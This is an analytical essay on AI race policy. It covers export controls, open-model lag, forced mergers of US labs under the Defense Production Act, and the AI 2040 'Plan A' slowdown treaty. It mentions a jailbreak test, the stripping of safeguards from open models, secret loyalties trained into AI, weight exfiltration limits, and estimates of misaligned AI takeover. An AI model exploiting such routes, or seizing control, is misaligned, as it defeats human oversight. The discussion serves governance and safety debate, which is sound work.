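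In the good scenario, Congress and the White House close those loopholes. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, a few American labs are at the frontier, and an advance released in 2028 doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and democracies have time to set the rules and repair their cyber defenses.

In the bad scenario, the loopholes stay open or the government loosens the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy, army and security services. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI across poorer countries from data centers full of older chips, and the Chinese Communist Party gains influence over those markets without ever having the best model.

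Anthropic argues for a long lead partly on safety grounds. If Chinese labs are close behind, it expects companies in both countries to rush out models without enough testing, and governments to avoid regulating for fear of losing. It also notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

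Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, because tighter controls and a ban on distillation would weaken the cheap Chinese models that compete with its closed ones. This doesn't make its claims false. Ho, who has no such stake, also concluded that distillation helps followers considerably and that compute matters most. But he expected the gap between the US and China to stay about the same for two or three years or to widen somewhat, which is a much weaker claim than a promise of a two-year lead.

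How ambitious a 12-month lead would be depends on which tests one trusts. It would be nearly double the average seven-month lag of Chinese models, but only modestly longer than the eight to ten months by which open models trail on private tests. A two-year lead would far exceed the 14-month maximum that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

The good scenario also has several American labs at the front, and they could still pressure one another to move faster. Anthropic describes the lead in this scenario as time to set rules and gain leverage over Beijing, and doesn't include a pause in development. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted to use six months of a two-year lead for safety checks. Without such a plan, a long lead over China would improve safety less than the argument suggests.

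### The case for open models

Supporters of open models see benefits in a short lag behind closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open models with enabling research that closed models don't allow and with giving many more people access to powerful tools. Companies can adapt them to their own needs and keep their data in-house. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models are also safer because many more people can examine them.

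The June export order strengthened the argument about independence, since no government can switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes steering the EU's public purchasing, about €2 trillion a year, toward European open-weight developers. Developers that had demonstrated more safety would be allowed more openness. The paper also warns that one bad incident could discredit open models altogether, which is roughly what happens in Europe 2031.

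There is also a security argument against banning open models, which Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand discussed on the Interconnects podcast after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organizations it had chosen. A small bank outside that group could still use an open model to look for holes in its own systems. The argument is strongest for organizations that can fix the holes they find. An organization that can't update its software quickly gains little from the open model and faces attackers who have it too.

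A ban on open models would also need China's cooperation. Lambert (2026) noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the open models people had discussed over the previous year came from China, although Meta's Llama models had once led. An American ban alone would mostly stop American companies from releasing open models.

### Misuse and the freedom to slow down

After a closed model gains a dangerous capability, the lag before open models match it is roughly the time until anyone can use that capability without supervision, because users can strip an open model's safeguards. For hacking, this gives defenders about four to seven months.

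Defenders can do a lot in six months. Anthropic said that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But in October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Firefox updates itself within weeks, but many hospitals and water utilities run software that nobody has updated for years, and six months wouldn't be enough for them. Biological weapons are a worse problem, because no software update protects people from a disease.

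A short lag also limits how long a leader can pause on its own. In the copying model above, with δ at a half, a leader with an 18-month lead in progress loses it in 4.6 months if it stops completely. The follower then has nobody to copy and continues at its own pace, so after a year's pause it is about seven months of ordinary research ahead. If the follower could not copy, the leader would still be six months ahead after the year. Both results overstate the leader's position, because a follower that reaches the leader's level also gets AI that speeds up research.

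Keeping the best model internal therefore gives a leader more room to slow down, but leaves everyone else unsure how far ahead it is. A rival government that can't tell might assume the worst and speed up. Followers who release open weights also make a pause harder to negotiate, since a leader could reach an agreement with Moonshot or Z.ai but not with everyone who has downloaded their models. Those users would still need large numbers of chips to train anything much stronger, and a data center is hard to hide. Epoch AI, for example, tracks the growth of Horinger partly from satellite images.

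## Forced mergers and government control of AI companies

A company that slows down to make its AI safer can't do much to keep its rivals from catching up, but its government can. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends October 2027 training a safer but weaker model while DeepCent closes in. The US president then makes up for the lost time by moving computing power to OpenBrain from the other American companies.

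### The merger in the slowdown ending

In the AI 2027 scenario, officials first discuss nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, when they learn what Agent-2 can do. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only tightens the security terms in OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department. In August the White House prepares a fallback plan in case the American lead is threatened. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.

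In November the president uses the Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. China has 10%, so OpenBrain goes from having twice China's compute to having five times as much.

The team said the merger depends on the companies' leaders not suing and accepting token payments for their compute instead of holding out for astronomical ones. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. The team thought that taking the data centers from leaders who resisted would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute, but the merger can't reach 20 percentage points of that, because it is in small clusters, runs critical applications or is too hard to secure.

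The scenario calls this arrangement soft nationalization, meaning that the state directs a private developer through contracts, committees and legal powers without owning it. Five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, run the merged project. Each can read the others' exchanges with the AI, so that none of them can use it to plot against the rest.

The leaders of the trailing companies have good reasons to accept. They are well behind, their push for regulation has failed, and they have a low opinion of OpenBrain's safety record. A seat on the committee may be worth more to them than a company that has lost. This reasoning applies less well to the industry of late 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level. Each could reasonably expect to be the company the others join, so it would have little reason to accept a token payment.

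### China's centralized project

China begins merging its companies more than a year earlier in the story. In mid-2026 its leader orders AI companies to share information, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The government builds a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure offices and housing for the researchers, and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips.

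At first the companies share only ideas, because their chips are still finishing earlier work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and split tasks among their data centers. DeepCent's group starts with almost half of China's AI compute and has 75% by August 2027, with 60% at Tianwan and 15% at other sites doing less sensitive work.

The American merger is about as complete as China's, since 50 of 70 points is 71%. But China takes a year, even though its government doesn't have to worry about lawsuits, while the United States seems to take about a month. AI might explain some of the difference, because by late 2027 the Americans have AI engineers far better than anything the Chinese companies had in 2026. Even so, American companies would also have work to finish and customers to serve, so a month looks optimistic.

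### What the law allows

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three active titles of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies that expand production. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including one to set up voluntary agreements with industry.

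The law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished two Title I powers in the Lawfare article *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that the government regularly uses the first, which puts its orders, including those for software, ahead of other customers' orders. The second is much broader. It lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and has barely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies in the pandemic.

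A forced merger would need more than chips, and the Act covers some of its parts much better than others.

| What the merger needs | Power available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies rent chips to OpenBrain instead of its rivals | Title I allocation | Courts have rarely considered it |
| Rivals sell OpenBrain the chips they own | Title I compelled contracts | By default, a company may refuse to supply what it doesn't normally sell |
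| Rivals stop trying to build AGI | None directly | Losing their chips might stop them anyway |
| Rivals' researchers move to OpenBrain | None | The priority power leaves out employment contracts |
| The companies combine | Voluntary agreements, plus a federal decision not to bring an antitrust case | States and private companies could still sue |

The government's case would be strongest in the first row. Rozenshtein argues that an order is easier to defend if it demands a product the company already sells, and cloud companies rent out chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their chips, so orders to a handful of cloud companies could move most of the two developers' computing power without their consent. A separate section of the Act protects companies from damages claims when they break a contract to obey an order, so Anthropic probably couldn't recover its losses from Amazon. At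 least for companies that rent their chips, a merger by this route depends less on rival chief executives cooperating than the team assumed.

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use. Google would find it harder than Meta to argue that it doesn't sell computing power, because it has a large cloud business.

### The steel mills and the price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman had relied on his general powers as president, and the majority held that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution.

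A president who used Title I would have a stronger legal case, because Congress did pass that law. But the Act originally had a Title II, which let the president requisition property. Truman's lawyers thought its procedures were too slow for the emergency. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A company's lawyers could argue that a presidential order to sell its data centers to a rival amounts to requisition, and that Congress deliberately let that power lapse.

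Even a lawful order would cost the government money, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for taking private property, which courts usually measure by market value. OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the price. It paid about $16 billion for compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, or around $15,000 a year for each one. The other four big American developers were using about 4.4 million at the end of 2025, so renting that much at the same rate would cost some $66 billion a year.

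Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. The government would need new money from Congress to pay that rent, though OpenBrain could pay it, as it does in the story. The businesses are worth far more than a year's rent. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). It has had public shareholders since November, and some would probably sue directors who gave up its main business for a token sum.

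Whether a judge suspends the order early matters more than the final verdict. Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey a formal order under protest, since refusing is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days. Even the steel case, which moved quickly, took almost two months from seizure to final ruling. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs its rivals' chips only from November to about February, so a suspension in the first week could mean that the government wins the case but gets the chips too late. Without a suspension, the companies could win after their staff had already left and OpenBrain was too far ahead to catch.

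### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, but it let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, including the whole of the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025. They were next due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to December 11, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the bill in early September. As of December 5, the powers will expire in six days unless Congress renews them again.

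If the Defense Production Act lapses, the government can't put it to new uses, but existing uses can continue. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones until the Act is renewed, though they can arguably place new orders under contracts that already have it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon has high priority from late 2026, so OpenBrain could probably keep that priority during a lapse, but the president couldn't use the Act to start a forced merger of its rivals.

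Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One protects companies that obey orders under the act, and another lets the government set up voluntary agreements that give participants a defense against antitrust claims. Companies could use such an agreement to share safety research or divide up work, though it is less clear that it would cover a permanent merger. The government could therefore offer willing companies some legal protection for cooperating even if the rest of the act lapsed.

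In April the House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0. The bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would not be a serious obstacle to a merger, because the president declares national emergencies, and a president who believed that China was about to reach superintelligence first would hardly hesitate to declare one. By mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

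### Chips from three suppliers

At the end of 2025, pooling the chips of the five largest American developers would have given OpenAI about 3.5 times the compute it had. The equivalent figure for OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer in AI 2027, was 2.5 times, so AI 2027 did not exaggerate how much a merger could add.

A forced merger would have mattered less against China, since OpenAI alone already had more compute than all Chinese companies combined. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent has half as much compute as the leading US company, OpenBrain.

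Not all of that compute would be available for research. If the other four split theirs evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did, and the merger took only the research half, OpenAI's compute would have grown about 2.3 times. To get the rest, the government would have to cut off the businesses and people who use Claude and Gemini, including hospitals, banks and government agencies.

The companies also use different chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs. Anthropic used about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips on a single campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and SpaceX mostly use Nvidia's. Engineers have to adapt software to each kind of chip, and joining different kinds into one cluster is difficult.

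In *AI 2027* the Chinese project has this problem because it uses lower-quality chips of several makes, which strain the connections between them. The scenario treats it as mostly a matter of effort and testing, which suits AI systems working as engineers, and the stolen Agent-2 nearly fixes it within about a month. Current practice gives some support for this, since Anthropic already uses Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips at the same time. Learning to do that took a capable company years, but after a merger its engineers would be on the same project, if they stayed.

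How much the mix of chips matters also depends on how the project uses them. A single huge training run needs fast connections among very large numbers of chips, preferably identical ones. Running a million copies of an AI researcher doesn't, because each copy can work on its own group of chips in any building. The merged project could use the scattered chips for copies and small experiments and keep the best clusters for training, so its five-to-one advantage would hold for research but be smaller for the largest model it could train.

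Security could be a harder limit. A merged project's chips would sit in commercial data centers, many of which weren't designed to keep out Chinese intelligence. Concentrating everything at a few well-protected sites helps, as it does for DeepCent in the story, but it also creates a single point of failure. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in late 2027 and, including the slowdown from its own defenses, by 40% in February 2028.

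### Researchers who can leave

The Act does not let the government make researchers work for OpenBrain. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company, and some of its staff might refuse to work for OpenAI, particularly under a president who had just shut Anthropic down.

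Losing staff matters less in *AI 2027* because AI does most of the work by the time it happens. In May 2027 the Pentagon requires security clearances at OpenBrain, which pushes out some foreign staff, people with suspect politics and people sympathetic to AI safety, and the loss is "only somewhat costly". Losing staff in a 2026 merger would have mattered more, because people were still choosing what to research.

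In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can't make its safer models without the outside alignment researchers it recruits, who number in the hundreds by January. Alignment researchers tend to have strong views about who should build superintelligence and how fast, so a merger that looked like a power grab could drive them away. The scenario avoids this because the government merges the companies to slow down AI development, or at least to make slowing down feasible. A merger meant to speed up development might have trouble recruiting them.

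### What the US government did in 2026

The closest thing so far to the August plan in *AI 2027* was a threat against Anthropic. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use. The Pentagon had already agreed to a contract with Anthropic that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei until February 27 to accept the new terms, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if he didn't.

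Amodei refused. By Friday, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat. It was instead labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from Defense Department work. Rozenshtein had already noted that the two positions were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have required the government to say that Claude was essential to national defense, while the label implies that it is a danger.

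Anthropic sued in March, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's measures illegal, ruling that the government couldn't impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk label, imposed under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

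The dispute counts against the team's assumption that company leaders would cooperate. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts for months over two contract clauses, and it would have far more to lose in a merger. The comparison isn't exact, since Hegseth offered Anthropic nothing in exchange, while the company leaders in *AI 2027* get seats on the committee. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so resistance might have been limited to one company out of five, though that company had the top-ranked model by November.

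Rozenshtein thought the threat might work without reaching a court if it was credible enough to make Anthropic change its behavior, but it didn't work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said using the Act as a weapon against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement behind it. A president has to take that seriously, because Congress must renew the Act every few years, or every few months.

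The June export controls had a quicker effect, leading Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government later lifted the controls, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor to the general public. The episode is strong evidence that the US government can stop a company from selling a frontier model almost overnight, but not that it could run the company or give its chips to a competitor.

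Such controls could even help create a leader like OpenBrain. A company that can't sell its best model can still use it for research, though it would lose revenue and need investors willing to wait.

The government could also buy shares. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that the Pentagon has already taken stakes in private companies, and that in June a Senate panel proposed limits on them, along with an oversight board and regular briefings. H.R. 7688 would also limit stakes taken under the Defense Production Act. A stake gives the government a share of the profits and perhaps some votes. It doesn't by itself move compute from one company to another, but a government that owned part of every leading developer could arrange a merger more easily.

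In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5 they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they didn't announce a pause. The agency requested this rather than ordering it, and it seems to have got some of what it wanted. The request covered one narrow subject with an obvious security risk, which is much easier to agree on than giving up a company.

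### Renting chips from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed, without any government order, to rent computing power from a competitor, SpaceX. It will pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price is well above the usual rate.

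SpaceX had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Memphis sites at the end of 2025, so it rented out more than half of its compute there. This resembles the merger in *AI 2027*, in which trailing companies hand most of their compute to a leader, but it was an ordinary business deal that got SpaceX a good price and required no litigation.

The rental was also much smaller, since Colossus 1 accounts for about 2% of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, whereas the president in the scenario moves 30% of the world total. SpaceX kept its own AI project going and planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than it had rented out. A company rents out capacity when it can't use it profitably or can replace it soon. Google rents chips to Anthropic on a similar basis, but it would probably stop if it thought those chips would determine who reached superintelligence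 first.

Markets can therefore concentrate compute in the company that will pay the most for it, as long as the sellers don't think the stakes are very high. In the scenario, the merger happens when everyone thinks the stakes are very high, and by then only the government could move that much compute that fast.

### The argument for public ownership

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a national project because he thought AI would become too powerful to leave to companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that the government should take over the companies if investors abandon them. They reasoned instead that the companies may never be profitable, because their models cost a great deal to train and go out of date within months, and competitors give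 away models that are only a few months behind.

One proposal would split each AI company in two. National laboratories would develop the models, with oversight from Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. Public utilities would run the data centers, as they do water and power. The models could be open, and the government could limit training according to cost and public benefit. Rival companies would no longer duplicate each other's enormous training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

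The proposal would also avoid the two hardest problems of a forced merger, because a failed company is cheap to buy and its shareholders have little left to sue over. But Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers like civil servants and let those who objected go elsewhere. If other private labs were still hiring, many of the best researchers would leave, and the publicly owned models would become outdated.

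Readers of Schneier's blog raised other objections. One thought the current administration would use public AI for authoritarian control rather than the public good. Another said that if the companies failed, somebody would buy their assets, and a government with a $1.9 trillion deficit should not bail them out. A third replied that this was a peculiarly American view, since China, India, Japan and European countries run successful public enterprises.

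The first objection is the most serious because it also applies to a merger in a crisis. In *AI 2027*, the president has much more power over the merged project than any president would have over several competing companies, and some officials and executives fantasize about taking over the world. The executives on the committee limit what the president can do, but a government agency would have no such executives. Congress and the courts would have to limit the president instead, and OpenBrain's leaders in the scenario regard both as too slow to stop them.

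So far investors haven't rejected either company, and Anthropic's share sale in November set a record. Schneier and Sanders would also have the laboratories stop trying to replace people with AGI and concentrate on making AI useful, so public ownership would slow the race under their plan, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted it mainly to win the race.

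## AI 2040: a plan that lets dozens of companies catch up

A forced merger would end the race between American companies, but it would also leave a few executives and officials in charge of the strongest AI in the world. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now recommends the opposite approach in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. Like the earlier report, *AI 2040* tells a story with specific dates, but the project calls its Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, nearly all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies reach the frontier. Each government also accepts that its rival could destroy much of its computing power if the agreement collapsed. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

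The scenario's predictions start from the assumption that governments have adopted the plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team assumed adoption so it could work out the consequences and see whether the plan fails. The scenario's good outcome is therefore not evidence that anyone will try the plan. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements, that five of the scenario's six authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%.

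### From one winner to many

In *AI 2027*, one company is a few months ahead. The team no longer expects the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. It thinks both a single winner and a close race would be dangerous.

A single winner of the AI race might build a misaligned AI, but AI 2040 also describes a danger if the AI does what its owners want. A tiny group, possibly one person, would then control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world. The owners could also train secret loyalties into an AI that armies and governments depend on.

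Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year, with several halts to reassess and perhaps to retrain with a different design. A company with a rival one month behind can't take that long without losing its lead. A country that expects its rival to build superintelligence first also has a reason to start a war.

Merging the companies reduces the pressure to hurry but concentrates power, while adding companies spreads power but increases the pressure. Plan A is meant to avoid this trade-off by first slowing everyone down with a treaty. Once no company can gain much by hurrying, extra companies add little pressure and still spread power more widely.

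In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo objects to an oligopoly as well as a monopoly. He wants AI to become a commodity, with many equivalent products and a public record of how each company trained its models, like the ingredients on a food label. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the plan's supplements, adds that if a government fed its people propaganda through AI, they could turn to a foreign model.

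### Counting chips and publishing research

The deal begins in 2029, when companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. Within a year, the two governments account for every owner of more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Each government's inspectors visit the other country's data centers. Existing models keep running, but all new training stops while engineers install devices that can detect it. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, this hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first, and later 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data center.

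By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, 1% is still 2.8 million, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Research restarts in 2030, with two kinds of data center. Inference centers run approved models for customers, whose everyday conversations stay private. Research centers hold everything needed to train new models, and American and Chinese monitors log what happens there. The companies still own their equipment, but anyone can buy time on it and run experiments on the newest models. Code and training methods become public almost immediately, but model weights don't, so users can't strip out the safeguards as they can with an open-weight model.

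To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a research center to about one megabyte per second and copies all of it to a public database. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's explanation of the scenario, says stealing the weights over the network would take decades. The limit alone wouldn't make it take that long. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would get out in about four months if it used the whole connection. But the thief would have to disguise it as ordinary research traffic that anyone can read.

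### What stops a company from breaking away

Publication removes much of the advantage a company gets from better methods. The supplement very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this system. The estimate falls to about 47% if only approved reports and the researchers themselves could leave the secure area, and to about 14% if the researchers also had to stay inside. Large training datasets account for much of the progress that doesn't spread.

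Openness should also make some dangerous research less tempting. Many researchers would like AI to keep reasoning in readable text, but each company has a reason to explore less readable methods in case a rival does so first. If every competitor could see and copy the result, a company would gain little from taking the risk.

The US and China also limit progress directly by setting a ceiling on capability, which they raise together. They steer companies toward using more compute rather than better algorithms, because governments can shut down data centers but can't undo the spread of an algorithm. In 2035 capability stops rising at about the level of the best human experts, and AIs at that level spend the next few years doing alignment research under guard.

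The speed limit probably does more than the openness to keep companies level. In the copying model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader does ten months of research per month, the follower closes half the gap each month, and the lead settles at 18 months of progress. If the follower closed two thirds of the gap each month, the lead would still be 13.5 months. If the leader were instead held to two months of research per month, with copying unchanged, the lead would fall to two months. Kokotajlo says that catching up follows naturally from slowing down and sharing research.

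### Data centers in Mongolia

A slowdown that lets companies keep buying chips creates a new danger, because developers could use them all in a sudden race if the agreement failed. Tom Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" for this reason. In AI 2040, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, roughly 200 times the total at the start of the deal.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open research questions, gives the team's estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute makes takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for increases, a hundredfold increase would make takeoff 36 times faster, so a one-year takeoff would last about ten days. The estimate is unreliable for so large an increase, since some experiments take time however many chips there are, but it explains why the team wants a way to get rid of the extra chips.

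The US and China therefore build their new data centers within easy reach of each other, with China building in Canada and the US in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the US and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips rather than hand them over. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Another option is a kill switch that the rival controls. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

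The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project, and that this threat could keep the peace. They recommended building data centers far from cities, making them more transparent, and agreeing in advance on how each side would escalate.

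The version proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors needs no treaty to slow down. Each state watches its rivals and threatens to attack them, possibly on their own soil, so a misjudged attack could start a war. This version also relies on spies noticing a dangerous project in time. In Plan A, both sides consent to the threat, monitors are already inside the buildings, and destroying the chips should kill nobody. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted to keep AI chips away from terrorists, and Plan A's chip tracking would help with that.

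Carrying out the threat in Plan A would do more damage as the economy comes to depend on the chips. By 2035 in the story, AIs and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by economic value, so destroying the data centers would cripple both countries. That is a strong reason not to break the deal, but it would also make a false alarm disastrous.

### How the plan compares with the alternatives

Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, assuming the US tries each one from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the figures below. Takeoff here means the period between an AI that automates coding and one that could take over the world.

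| Plan | Who builds frontier AI | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Authors' odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Dozens of companies in many countries | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | One merged American project | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | Regulated American companies, with China behind | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
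| C: the leader spends its lead on safety | A leading company with rivals close behind | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Several companies at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A beats B, C and D. The authors disagree much more about racing than about Plan A. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10% chance of avoiding takeover, while Greenblatt gives it 55%. Individual estimates for Plan A range only from 70% to 81%. Plan A would therefore add at least 60 percentage points over Plan D by Kokotajlo's estimates, and at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

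These estimates are little evidence about whether having many companies makes AI safer, because Plan A also gives researchers six times as long as Plan D and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety work. Those advantages could account for the whole difference. A better test would compare Plan A with an equally slow international project that had a monopoly on frontier AI. Larsen lists such a project, a "CERN for AI", among the plans he would like someone to write up in detail.

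### Secret projects and a collapsing deal

A secret project has more to gain if the public companies stop at expert level in 2035, because it could keep going and pass them, and it could use the methods they publish. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the team's model says a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. In the model, such a project has about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040.

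Larsen's estimate of how compute affects speed suggests that takeoff would be about 14 times slower with 30 times less compute, so a year's work would take 14 years. Alexander also reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade. But Larsen's range is 6 to 22 years, and at the short end the cheaters would finish before 2040, even without help from published research.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain from signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. That is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, since China would get the American slowdown without cheating and could lose it if caught.

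The team worries more that the agreement itself will fail. It estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement dissolves or badly degrades by 2040, five times the chance it gives a successful secret project. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before expiring in 2026, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

Fear of collapse is also the main reason the team doesn't recommend Plan S, an indefinite halt, though it thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A. If a halt broke down after ten years, the race would resume with less safety research done. One critic, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong, proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that restarting would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips would matter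 much more in a world that had dismantled its own.

The same critic doubted that regulators could hold back better algorithms. In his example, an Indian company finds a training technique that makes its model subtly smarter. American regulators have 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time they act, rivals in Europe and the US have copied the technique. He thought regulation would at most halve the pace of progress. That would stretch a one-year takeoff to two years, which is closer to Lifland's Plan B than to Lifland's Plan A.

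### Openness, misuse and investment

Ajeya Cotra sees great value in open research. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra writes that when METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each request for information. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss them. Cotra argues that with full openness, outsiders could look for problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and checking whether a company followed a rule would be almost trivial.

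Cotra also thinks openness on this scale would be very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. Audits could catch many dangerous practices, but they would do much less to help dozens of companies catch up, because the audited companies would keep most of their secrets.

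Openness would also reduce the reward for investing. Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for compute, and it could struggle to pay if every rival offered an equivalent model. It could still compete on price and service, and in the story the demand for AI grows enormously. The team partly intends to weaken the incentives to improve algorithms, but some would remain, because being first would still bring customers and researchers like to publish. On the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Romeo Dean accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

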